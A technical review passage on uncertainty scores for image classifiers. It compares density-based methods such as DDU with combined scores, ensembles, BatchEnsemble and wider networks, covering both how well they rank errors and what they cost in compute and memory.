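Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derive the best rule for a system that receives both familiar images and images from outside its training distribution. It should accept at least a minimum share $t$ of familiar images, make few errors on those it accepts, and reject unfamiliar ones. The best uncertainty score adds two terms:

$$s(x) = r(x) + \frac{\alpha\,t}{1-\alpha}\,g(x), \qquad g(x) = \frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)}$$

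Here $r(x)$ is the chance that the prediction is wrong if the image is familiar, $p_O$ and $p_I$ are the densities of unfamiliar and familiar images, and $\alpha$ is the relative penalty for accepting an unfamiliar image. The rule needs both terms, so no single existing score is optimal. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) reaches the same combination for three formulations of the problem.

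If unfamiliar images are equally likely everywhere in feature space, $g$ is proportional to one divided by the density that DDU estimates. Suppose the second term adds 0.001 to the score at (2, 0) in the two-feature example. It then adds the following elsewhere:

| Features | Chance of error, $r$ | Added by the density term |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| (2, 3) | 0.0003 | 0.09 |
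| (2, 4) | 0.0003 | 3 |
| (2, 5) | 0.0003 | 268 |

The sum behaves much like DDU's gate. Near the training data, the chance of error determines how suspect an image is, but far away the density term overrides it. An image directly above (2, 0) becomes as suspect as the coin toss at a distance of about 3.5 units, or about 2.8 units if the weight is ten times as large. The right place for a gate therefore depends on how common unfamiliar images are in each part of feature space and how much harm accepting one would do, neither of which can be determined from the densities of the training images.

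Franc and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Without assumptions about the distributions, no algorithm given only familiar data is guaranteed to get close to the best rule, however much data it has. DDU's quantile sets the share of familiar images that the gate rejects, but it can't control what share of useful predictions the gate discards under an unknown shift.

When the shift is purely gradual and every image still belongs to a known class, there are no outliers to reject. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the density term. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) reaches the same result with a different loss formula, in which only uncertainty about the label matters if there is no penalty for accepting outliers.

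The theory uses the true chance of error, but a real system has only the softmax's estimate of it. Density could therefore still help under gradual shift if it showed where that estimate is too low.

### Tests of combined scores

The best-known combination is the Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), from *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022). It joins softmax confidence $s_1$ with a feature-based score $s_2$ that tends to be lower for unfamiliar images. Written so that higher values mean more uncertainty, it is

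$$u(x) = (1 - s_1)\left(1 + e^{-b(s_2-a)}\right)$$

Developers set $a$ and $b$ from familiar images. When $s_2$ is well above $a$, the second factor is close to 1, so the uncertainty depends almost entirely on confidence. As $s_2$ falls below $a$, the factor grows rapidly. A prediction with confidence 0.98 has an uncertainty of 0.02 on an ordinary image, 0.04 where $s_2 = a$, and about 3 where $b(s_2-a) = -5$. For comparison, a prediction with confidence 0.60 on an ordinary image has an uncertainty of 0.40.

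SIRC is therefore a soft gate. If two images have the same feature score, SIRC ranks them by confidence, whereas a hard gate that rejects both discards that ranking. This should make SIRC safer when a whole set of images is equally blurred. Franc and colleagues proved that SIRC isn't optimal but confirmed that it works very well in practice.

Those tests mixed familiar images with new classes. The paper that introduced SIRC leaves corrupted images of known classes to future work and notes that a prediction on such an image can still be valid. Franc and colleagues' own method, POSCOD, beat both SIRC and the single scores they compared. It estimates $g$ from an unlabeled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, which a developer could record while the system is in use. But POSCOD also makes no allowance for valid predictions on corrupted images. It counts every image from outside the familiar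 distribution as one to reject, so if it were applied to blurred frogs, it would learn to detect blur.

Heng and Soh do test covariate shift. They turn the ratio $p_c/p_w$ into a practical score called Δ-MDS. It fits one set of Gaussians to the features of training images that the network classified correctly and another to those it got wrong, then compares the distances to the two sets:

$$s(x) = \min_i D_i^{\,w}(x) - \min_i D_i^{\,c}(x)$$

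$D_i^{\,c}$ and $D_i^{\,w}$ are squared Mahalanobis distances to the center of class $i$ among the right and wrong predictions, respectively. If a shift moves an image equally far from both sets, the two distances cancel, which removes the main fault of plain density. A second version, Δ-KNN, uses distances to the nearest training images instead of Gaussians. The paper also combines a distance score with a logit-based score, using a weight to balance them.

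They report that these scores consistently beat existing ones on image and language tasks, including tests with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. This is the most direct evidence that feature distances can help find errors under covariate shift when a score compares right predictions with wrong ones. However, it comes from the methods' developers. Δ-MDS also differs from DDU in that it shares covariance matrices between classes and needs no special training.

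Δ-MDS also learns from the network's errors, so it needs enough of them. A network that classifies 99.9% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images correctly misclassifies only 50, an average of five per class. That is very little data for estimating where errors lie, and errors on clean training images may not resemble errors on blurred ones.

Heng and Soh also found that the gap between the two largest logits generally beat softmax confidence, and it requires no Gaussians. Any score that uses density, including a combined score, should therefore have to beat that gap too.

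Other combinations don't test DDU's rule either. Postels and colleagues mention DEUP, which predicts a model's error from a feature density and an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, but they don't include it in their comparison. *Density-Softmax* (2023), which scales the logits by density, reports the lowest calibration error on misclassified CIFAR-100-C images. Accuracy on misclassified images is zero, so their calibration error equals the average confidence, and a method can lower it by being less confident about everything.

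### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could fill the empty cell in the table of methods by training ten residual networks on CIFAR-10 with spectral normalization and fitting DDU's Gaussians to each one. They would rank the test images by density under each network, then average each image's ten ranks. Pooling the features themselves would be meaningless because separately trained networks don't share a coordinate system. The averaged score would reflect uncertainty about the weights and still not depend on the class boundary.

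They would measure error-ranking AUROC within each corruption and severity, so that a score couldn't gain from detecting corruption. The same networks would also provide the other comparisons:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average density rank of ten networks against the density of one | fixed weights | the average ranks errors much better |
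| Ratio of right to wrong densities against plain density, on the same features | ignored boundary | the ratio ranks errors much better |
| Density with and without spectral normalization, and with MIR's reconstruction training, at similar accuracy | misleading distances | density improves without spectral normalization or with reconstruction |
| Density and entropy together against entropy alone | density as a gate | the combination wins within single severities |

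The ratio and the combined score have settings that could be tuned on Hendrycks and Dietterich's four extra corruptions, leaving the 15 main ones for the test.

If averaging over ten networks made density rank errors almost as well as the ensemble does, fixed weights would be the main reason the gains shrink. The two-Gaussian calculation suggests that averaging would help less than that, because it doesn't identify which departures from the training data matter for the prediction.

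## How much compute do density methods save for the same quality?

On CIFAR-10, DDU took twice as long to train as an ordinary network and about a third longer to process an image. An ensemble of five networks takes far longer, but the difference counts as a saving only on tasks where DDU's scores are as good as the ensemble's. With 1,000 classes, DDU's covariance matrices also need far more memory than an ensemble does.

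### Measured running times

Postels and colleagues timed most of their methods on one V100 data-center GPU, using CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-50. Their table has no ensemble, so the last two rows below are the ordinary network's times multiplied by five and ten. All times are in milliseconds per image.

| Method | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| MC dropout, ten passes | 1.13 | 5.17 |
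| DUQ | 3.68 | 0.35 |
| SNGP | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| MIR | 1.34 | 0.55 |
| DDU | 2.26 | 0.49 |
| Five ordinary networks in sequence (calculated) | 5.70 | 1.80 |
| Ten ordinary networks in sequence (calculated) | 11.40 | 3.60 |

DDU's developers trained their CIFAR baselines for 350 epochs. If the training times are per image per epoch, 350 epochs would take about 5.5 hours for an ordinary network, 11 hours for DDU and 28 hours for five ordinary networks. Fitting DDU's Gaussians takes one more pass through the 50,000 training images, or about 18 seconds at the ordinary network's prediction speed.

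DDU's row may contain an error. The original table also has a row for a method called DUE, with the same two times and a citation to the DDU paper. Postels and colleagues left DUE out of their experiments, so its row is probably DDU's, duplicated by mistake. DDU's times are plausible, though. SNGP, which also uses spectral normalization, takes about as long to train, and MIR, which also fits Gaussians, takes about as long to make predictions.

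The doubled training time is harder to explain. Postels and colleagues estimate that spectral normalization takes about as much compute as processing one more image in each training batch, which would add about 1% with 128 images per batch. The measured overhead may come from their software, since graphics processors are inefficient at running many small operations in sequence. If so, better code could bring DDU's training time close to that of an ordinary network. A developer can also skip spectral normalization and fit Gaussians to an already trained network, though this usually makes detection slightly worse.

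An ensemble's members can run at the same time. On five processors, five networks could return their answers in about 0.36 ms, slightly faster than DDU on one, but they would use more hardware and energy. MC dropout is faster to train than DDU but slower at prediction. It trains as fast as an ordinary network, but its ten passes take 14 times as long at prediction.

### The cost of one covariance matrix per class

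With $K$ classes and $d$ features, DDU stores $K$ matrices of size $d \times d$. Scoring an image takes about $Kd^2$ multiplications because DDU computes the image's distance from every class.

With ten classes, the matrices need little memory or compute. The Wide-ResNet-28-10 in the DDU paper has 640 features, so its matrices hold 4.1 million numbers and take up 16 MB. A ResNet-50 with 2,048 features would need 42 million numbers, which is more than the network has weights, but still only 168 MB. A V100 can do 42 million multiplications in less than a hundredth of a millisecond. The 0.13 ms that DDU adds to prediction in the timings is therefore mostly software overhead, and is a poor guide to how much time DDU would add with more classes.

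ImageNet has $K = 1{,}000$ classes and a ResNet-50 produces $d = 2{,}048$ features, so DDU's covariance matrices hold 4.2 billion numbers, or 16.8 GB in 32-bit precision. A ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, which take up 0.1 GB, so five networks need 0.5 GB. Scoring one image with DDU takes 4.2 billion multiplications, about as many as a forward pass through the network. Prediction with DDU on ImageNet therefore takes close to the compute of two networks.

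Counting multiplications can understate the delay. To score a single image, the processor has to read all 16.8 GB from memory, which takes about 19 ms on a V100 that reads 900 GB per second. Scoring many images together divides this time among them, but a car or a robot often has to process each image as it arrives.

Developers can reduce the cost in several ways. The table gives the results for ImageNet, including the class means:

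| What the software stores | Memory | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| One full matrix per class | 16.8 GB | 4.2 billion |
| One triangular factor per class | 8.4 GB | 2.1 billion |
| 50 directions per class | 0.42 GB | 0.10 billion |
| One matrix for all classes | 0.025 GB | 0.006 billion |

The triangular factor gives the same density as the full matrix. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so half of its numbers are redundant.

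Sharing one matrix between all classes saves the most. The squared distance to class $c$ expands to

$$(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c) = z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - 2\,(\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c)^\top z + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The first term is the same for every class, so the software computes it once per image. The software can compute $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and the last term before processing any images. Each class then requires only $d$ multiplications per image instead of $d^2$.

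A low-rank approximation keeps a separate shape for each class. It stores the $r$ directions $u_j$ in which the class varies most, with extra variances $\lambda_j$, and assumes the same small variance $\varepsilon$ everywhere else:

$$(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left[\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert^2 - \sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\varepsilon}\bigl(u_j^\top(z-\mu_c)\bigr)^2\right]$$

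This takes about $Kdr$ multiplications, so 50 directions cost about a fortieth of the full matrices.

These two shortcuts change the score, so a developer would have to test the quality again. Sharing one matrix across classes might even improve the quality on ImageNet, where each class has too few images to estimate its own matrix reliably.

Semantic segmentation scores each location in the feature grid separately, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of locations. With 20 Gaussians and 1,024 features, each location takes 21 million multiplications, and a grid of 128 × 256 locations takes about 690 billion. Reducing the features to 32 numbers first, as Postels and colleagues did for MIR, lowers the total to about 1.7 billion, including the reduction itself, but may make the density less sensitive.

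### Savings at equal quality

A method saves compute only if it does a task as well as a method that uses more compute, and no method that uses less does it equally well. DDU doesn't save compute for ranking errors on corrupted CIFAR images, because softmax entropy ranked them better and uses less compute. SNGP ranked them better than softmax entropy, but took about twice as long to train and 22% longer to make predictions.

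On ImageNet, an ordinary network also detected new classes similar to the training classes better than DDU did in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues. With temperature scaling, the ordinary network was slightly better on dissimilar images too. DDU therefore saved no compute for the same quality on either test, and its covariance matrices took up an additional 16.8 GB.

CIFAR-10 is the best case for DDU. There, its density detected CIFAR-100 images better than an ordinary network and about as well as ten networks scored by mutual information. Using the times from Postels and colleagues, DDU would save 80% of the ensemble's training time and 86% of its prediction time. But ten networks may be more than the task needs. The right comparison is with the smallest ensemble that does as well as DDU:

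| Networks needed to match DDU | Training time DDU saves | Prediction time DDU saves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 32% |
| 3 | 34% | 55% |
| 5 | 60% | 73% |
| 10 | 80% | 86% |

If an ensemble of two networks were enough to match DDU, DDU would save almost no training time. The DDU paper's results suggest that it takes more than two on some tests, since DDU did about as well as an ensemble of five on CIFAR-10 and beat an ensemble of three on ImageNet-O. An ensemble's extra compute also makes its predictions more accurate, which a detection score doesn't measure.

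Active learning experiments also allow a comparison at equal quality, by counting the labels each method needs to reach a fixed accuracy. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labeled handwritten digits and added five per round, retraining a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs each time. Unlike the test described earlier, this one used clean digits, not ambiguous ones. To reach 90% accuracy, selection by softmax entropy needed 245 labels and by DDU's density 160. An ensemble of three networks needed 155 with mutual information and 185 with predictive entropy.

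DDU therefore matched the ensemble's best result with one network per round. Its developers call it three times faster than the ensemble, which assumes that a DDU network trains as fast as an ordinary one. If it takes twice as long, as in the timings by Postels and colleagues, DDU would use about 30% less training compute than the ensemble scored by mutual information, and about 15% less than softmax entropy, which needs more rounds. These estimates add up all the rounds and assume that the compute for each is proportional to the number of labeled digits. For many users, the 85 labels saved would matter more than the compute.

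### BatchEnsemble

DDU also has to compete with cheaper substitutes for an ensemble. BatchEnsemble, one of the best known, keeps one shared weight matrix $W$ per layer and gives each member $i$ two small vectors, $r_i$ and $s_i$, that rescale its rows and columns:

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top$$

Here $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. For a four-member ensemble and a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, separate networks need about 1.05 million weights, while BatchEnsemble needs about 266,000, which is 1.6% more than one network.

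Sharing $W$ among the ensemble's members mainly saves memory. Each member rescales the input differently before multiplying it by $W$, so four members still need four multiplications by $W$. Running them together in one batch uses a processor more efficiently but doesn't reduce the amount of computation. Postels and colleagues similarly object that efficient ensembles in general may still be impractical when compute is limited.

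In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs with five random seeds. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 and on detecting house numbers. The disagreement column shows the mutual information between members, averaged over the corrupted images.

| Method | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | Disagreement, corrupted | AUROC, house numbers |
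|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 55.8% | 32.3% | – | 0.893 |
| MC dropout | 57.8% | 25.1% | 0.088 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 20.6% | 0.176 | 0.924 |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7% | 30.8% | 0.008 | 0.888 |

BatchEnsemble was close to the single network on every measure. On corrupted images, its members disagreed about a twentieth as much as the deep ensemble's, so their disagreement carried little information about uncertainty. MC dropout reduced calibration error more than BatchEnsemble did but didn't improve detection of house numbers. Even the deep ensemble was badly overconfident at this severity, with an ECE of about 21%.

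In a second experiment, Zamyatin and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and compared four ensemble members directly. The BatchEnsemble members had almost identical weights and made almost identical predictions on familiar, corrupted and unfamiliar images. The members of a deep ensemble differed in both their weights and their predictions.

They also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight settings open to separate networks. This proof is weaker evidence than the experiments, because even such a small set can contain networks that behave very differently from one another. The experiments show that training didn't find such networks.

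The result may depend on scale. BatchEnsemble's developers reported better results with wider and deeper networks trained for 250 to 375 epochs. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the discrepancy to this difference and suspect that much of the earlier gain came from larger networks. They leave testing in the developers' setting for future work.

### One larger network

Another option is to spend the ensemble's compute on a single larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider network, WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. The two approaches also helped on mostly the same images; their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

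Abe and colleagues then asked whether disagreement between networks is a separate source of information about shift. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which splits an ensemble's uncertainty exactly into two parts:

$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\sum_k \mathrm{Var}_m\,[p_m(k)]}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p_m)}_{\text{average member}}$$

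If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.5 and 0.5, the networks' average uncertainty is 0.34 and their disagreement adds 0.08, for a total of 0.42.

Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images, as expected. But they disagreed nearly equally on familiar and shifted images that had the same average member uncertainty. This held for ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, including in tests on corrupted images. The extra disagreement under shift therefore came with higher uncertainty in the individual networks, which a single network can also express.

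This challenges the usual explanation of why ensembles work, but it doesn't show that a larger network saves compute. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights and multiplications, so a network twice as wide takes about as much compute to run as four of the original. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward and suggest that the choice between them may depend on the available budget.

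Ovadia and colleagues found earlier that doubling the number of filters didn't improve calibration under medium or heavy corruption, which seems to conflict with Abe and colleagues' finding. Both can be true, because Abe and colleagues compared single networks and ensembles that performed similarly on familiar images, and a wider network may perform worse than the ensemble on those images. They also found that a network's ECE on familiar images is a poor predictor of its ECE under shift, so they based their conclusion about calibration on a squared version of the error. Zamyatin and colleagues, citing work from 2020, argue that scaling and ensembling have fundamentally different advantages at equal numbers of parameters.

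If spectral normalization really doubles DDU's training time, a developer could use that time to train two ordinary networks, or one about 1.4 times as wide. Either would improve uncertainty and also accuracy, which fitting Gaussians does not improve.

### Distilled and last-layer ensembles

Distillation trains one network to imitate an ensemble's predictions. It reduces the compute needed for prediction to that of a single network but increases the compute needed for training, because the developer has to train the whole ensemble first. With five members and the times above, training would take at least 6.84 ms per image per epoch, three times as long as DDU, and prediction would take 0.36 ms. Distillation therefore suits a model that makes billions of predictions better than one that developers retrain often.

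A network that learns only the ensemble's average probabilities also loses the disagreement between members, though some versions of distillation train it to reproduce that disagreement. Even then, the network learns to imitate the ensemble only on the images used for distillation. Under shift, it may not become as uncertain as the ensemble on blurred images unless the developer includes blurred images in distillation.

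Last-layer methods model uncertainty only in the output layer. The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* groups them with single-pass methods, separately from efficient approximations of ensembles. An extra output layer for ImageNet takes about 2 million multiplications, or 0.05% of a ResNet-50's forward pass, so ten would add only about 0.5%. But all the output layers receive the same features, so disagreement between them can't make up for feature collapse.

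Results for last-layer methods depend on the task. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests on shifted images, two such methods did worse overall than an ordinary network. But in Hofman and colleagues' active learning tests on CIFAR-10, a variational Bayesian last layer and DUQ each came close to the ensembles while using only one network. Much of the ensembles' advantage came from better predictions rather than better choices of training images. Even ensembles trained on randomly chosen images matched a single network trained on the images that were hardest for it to classify.
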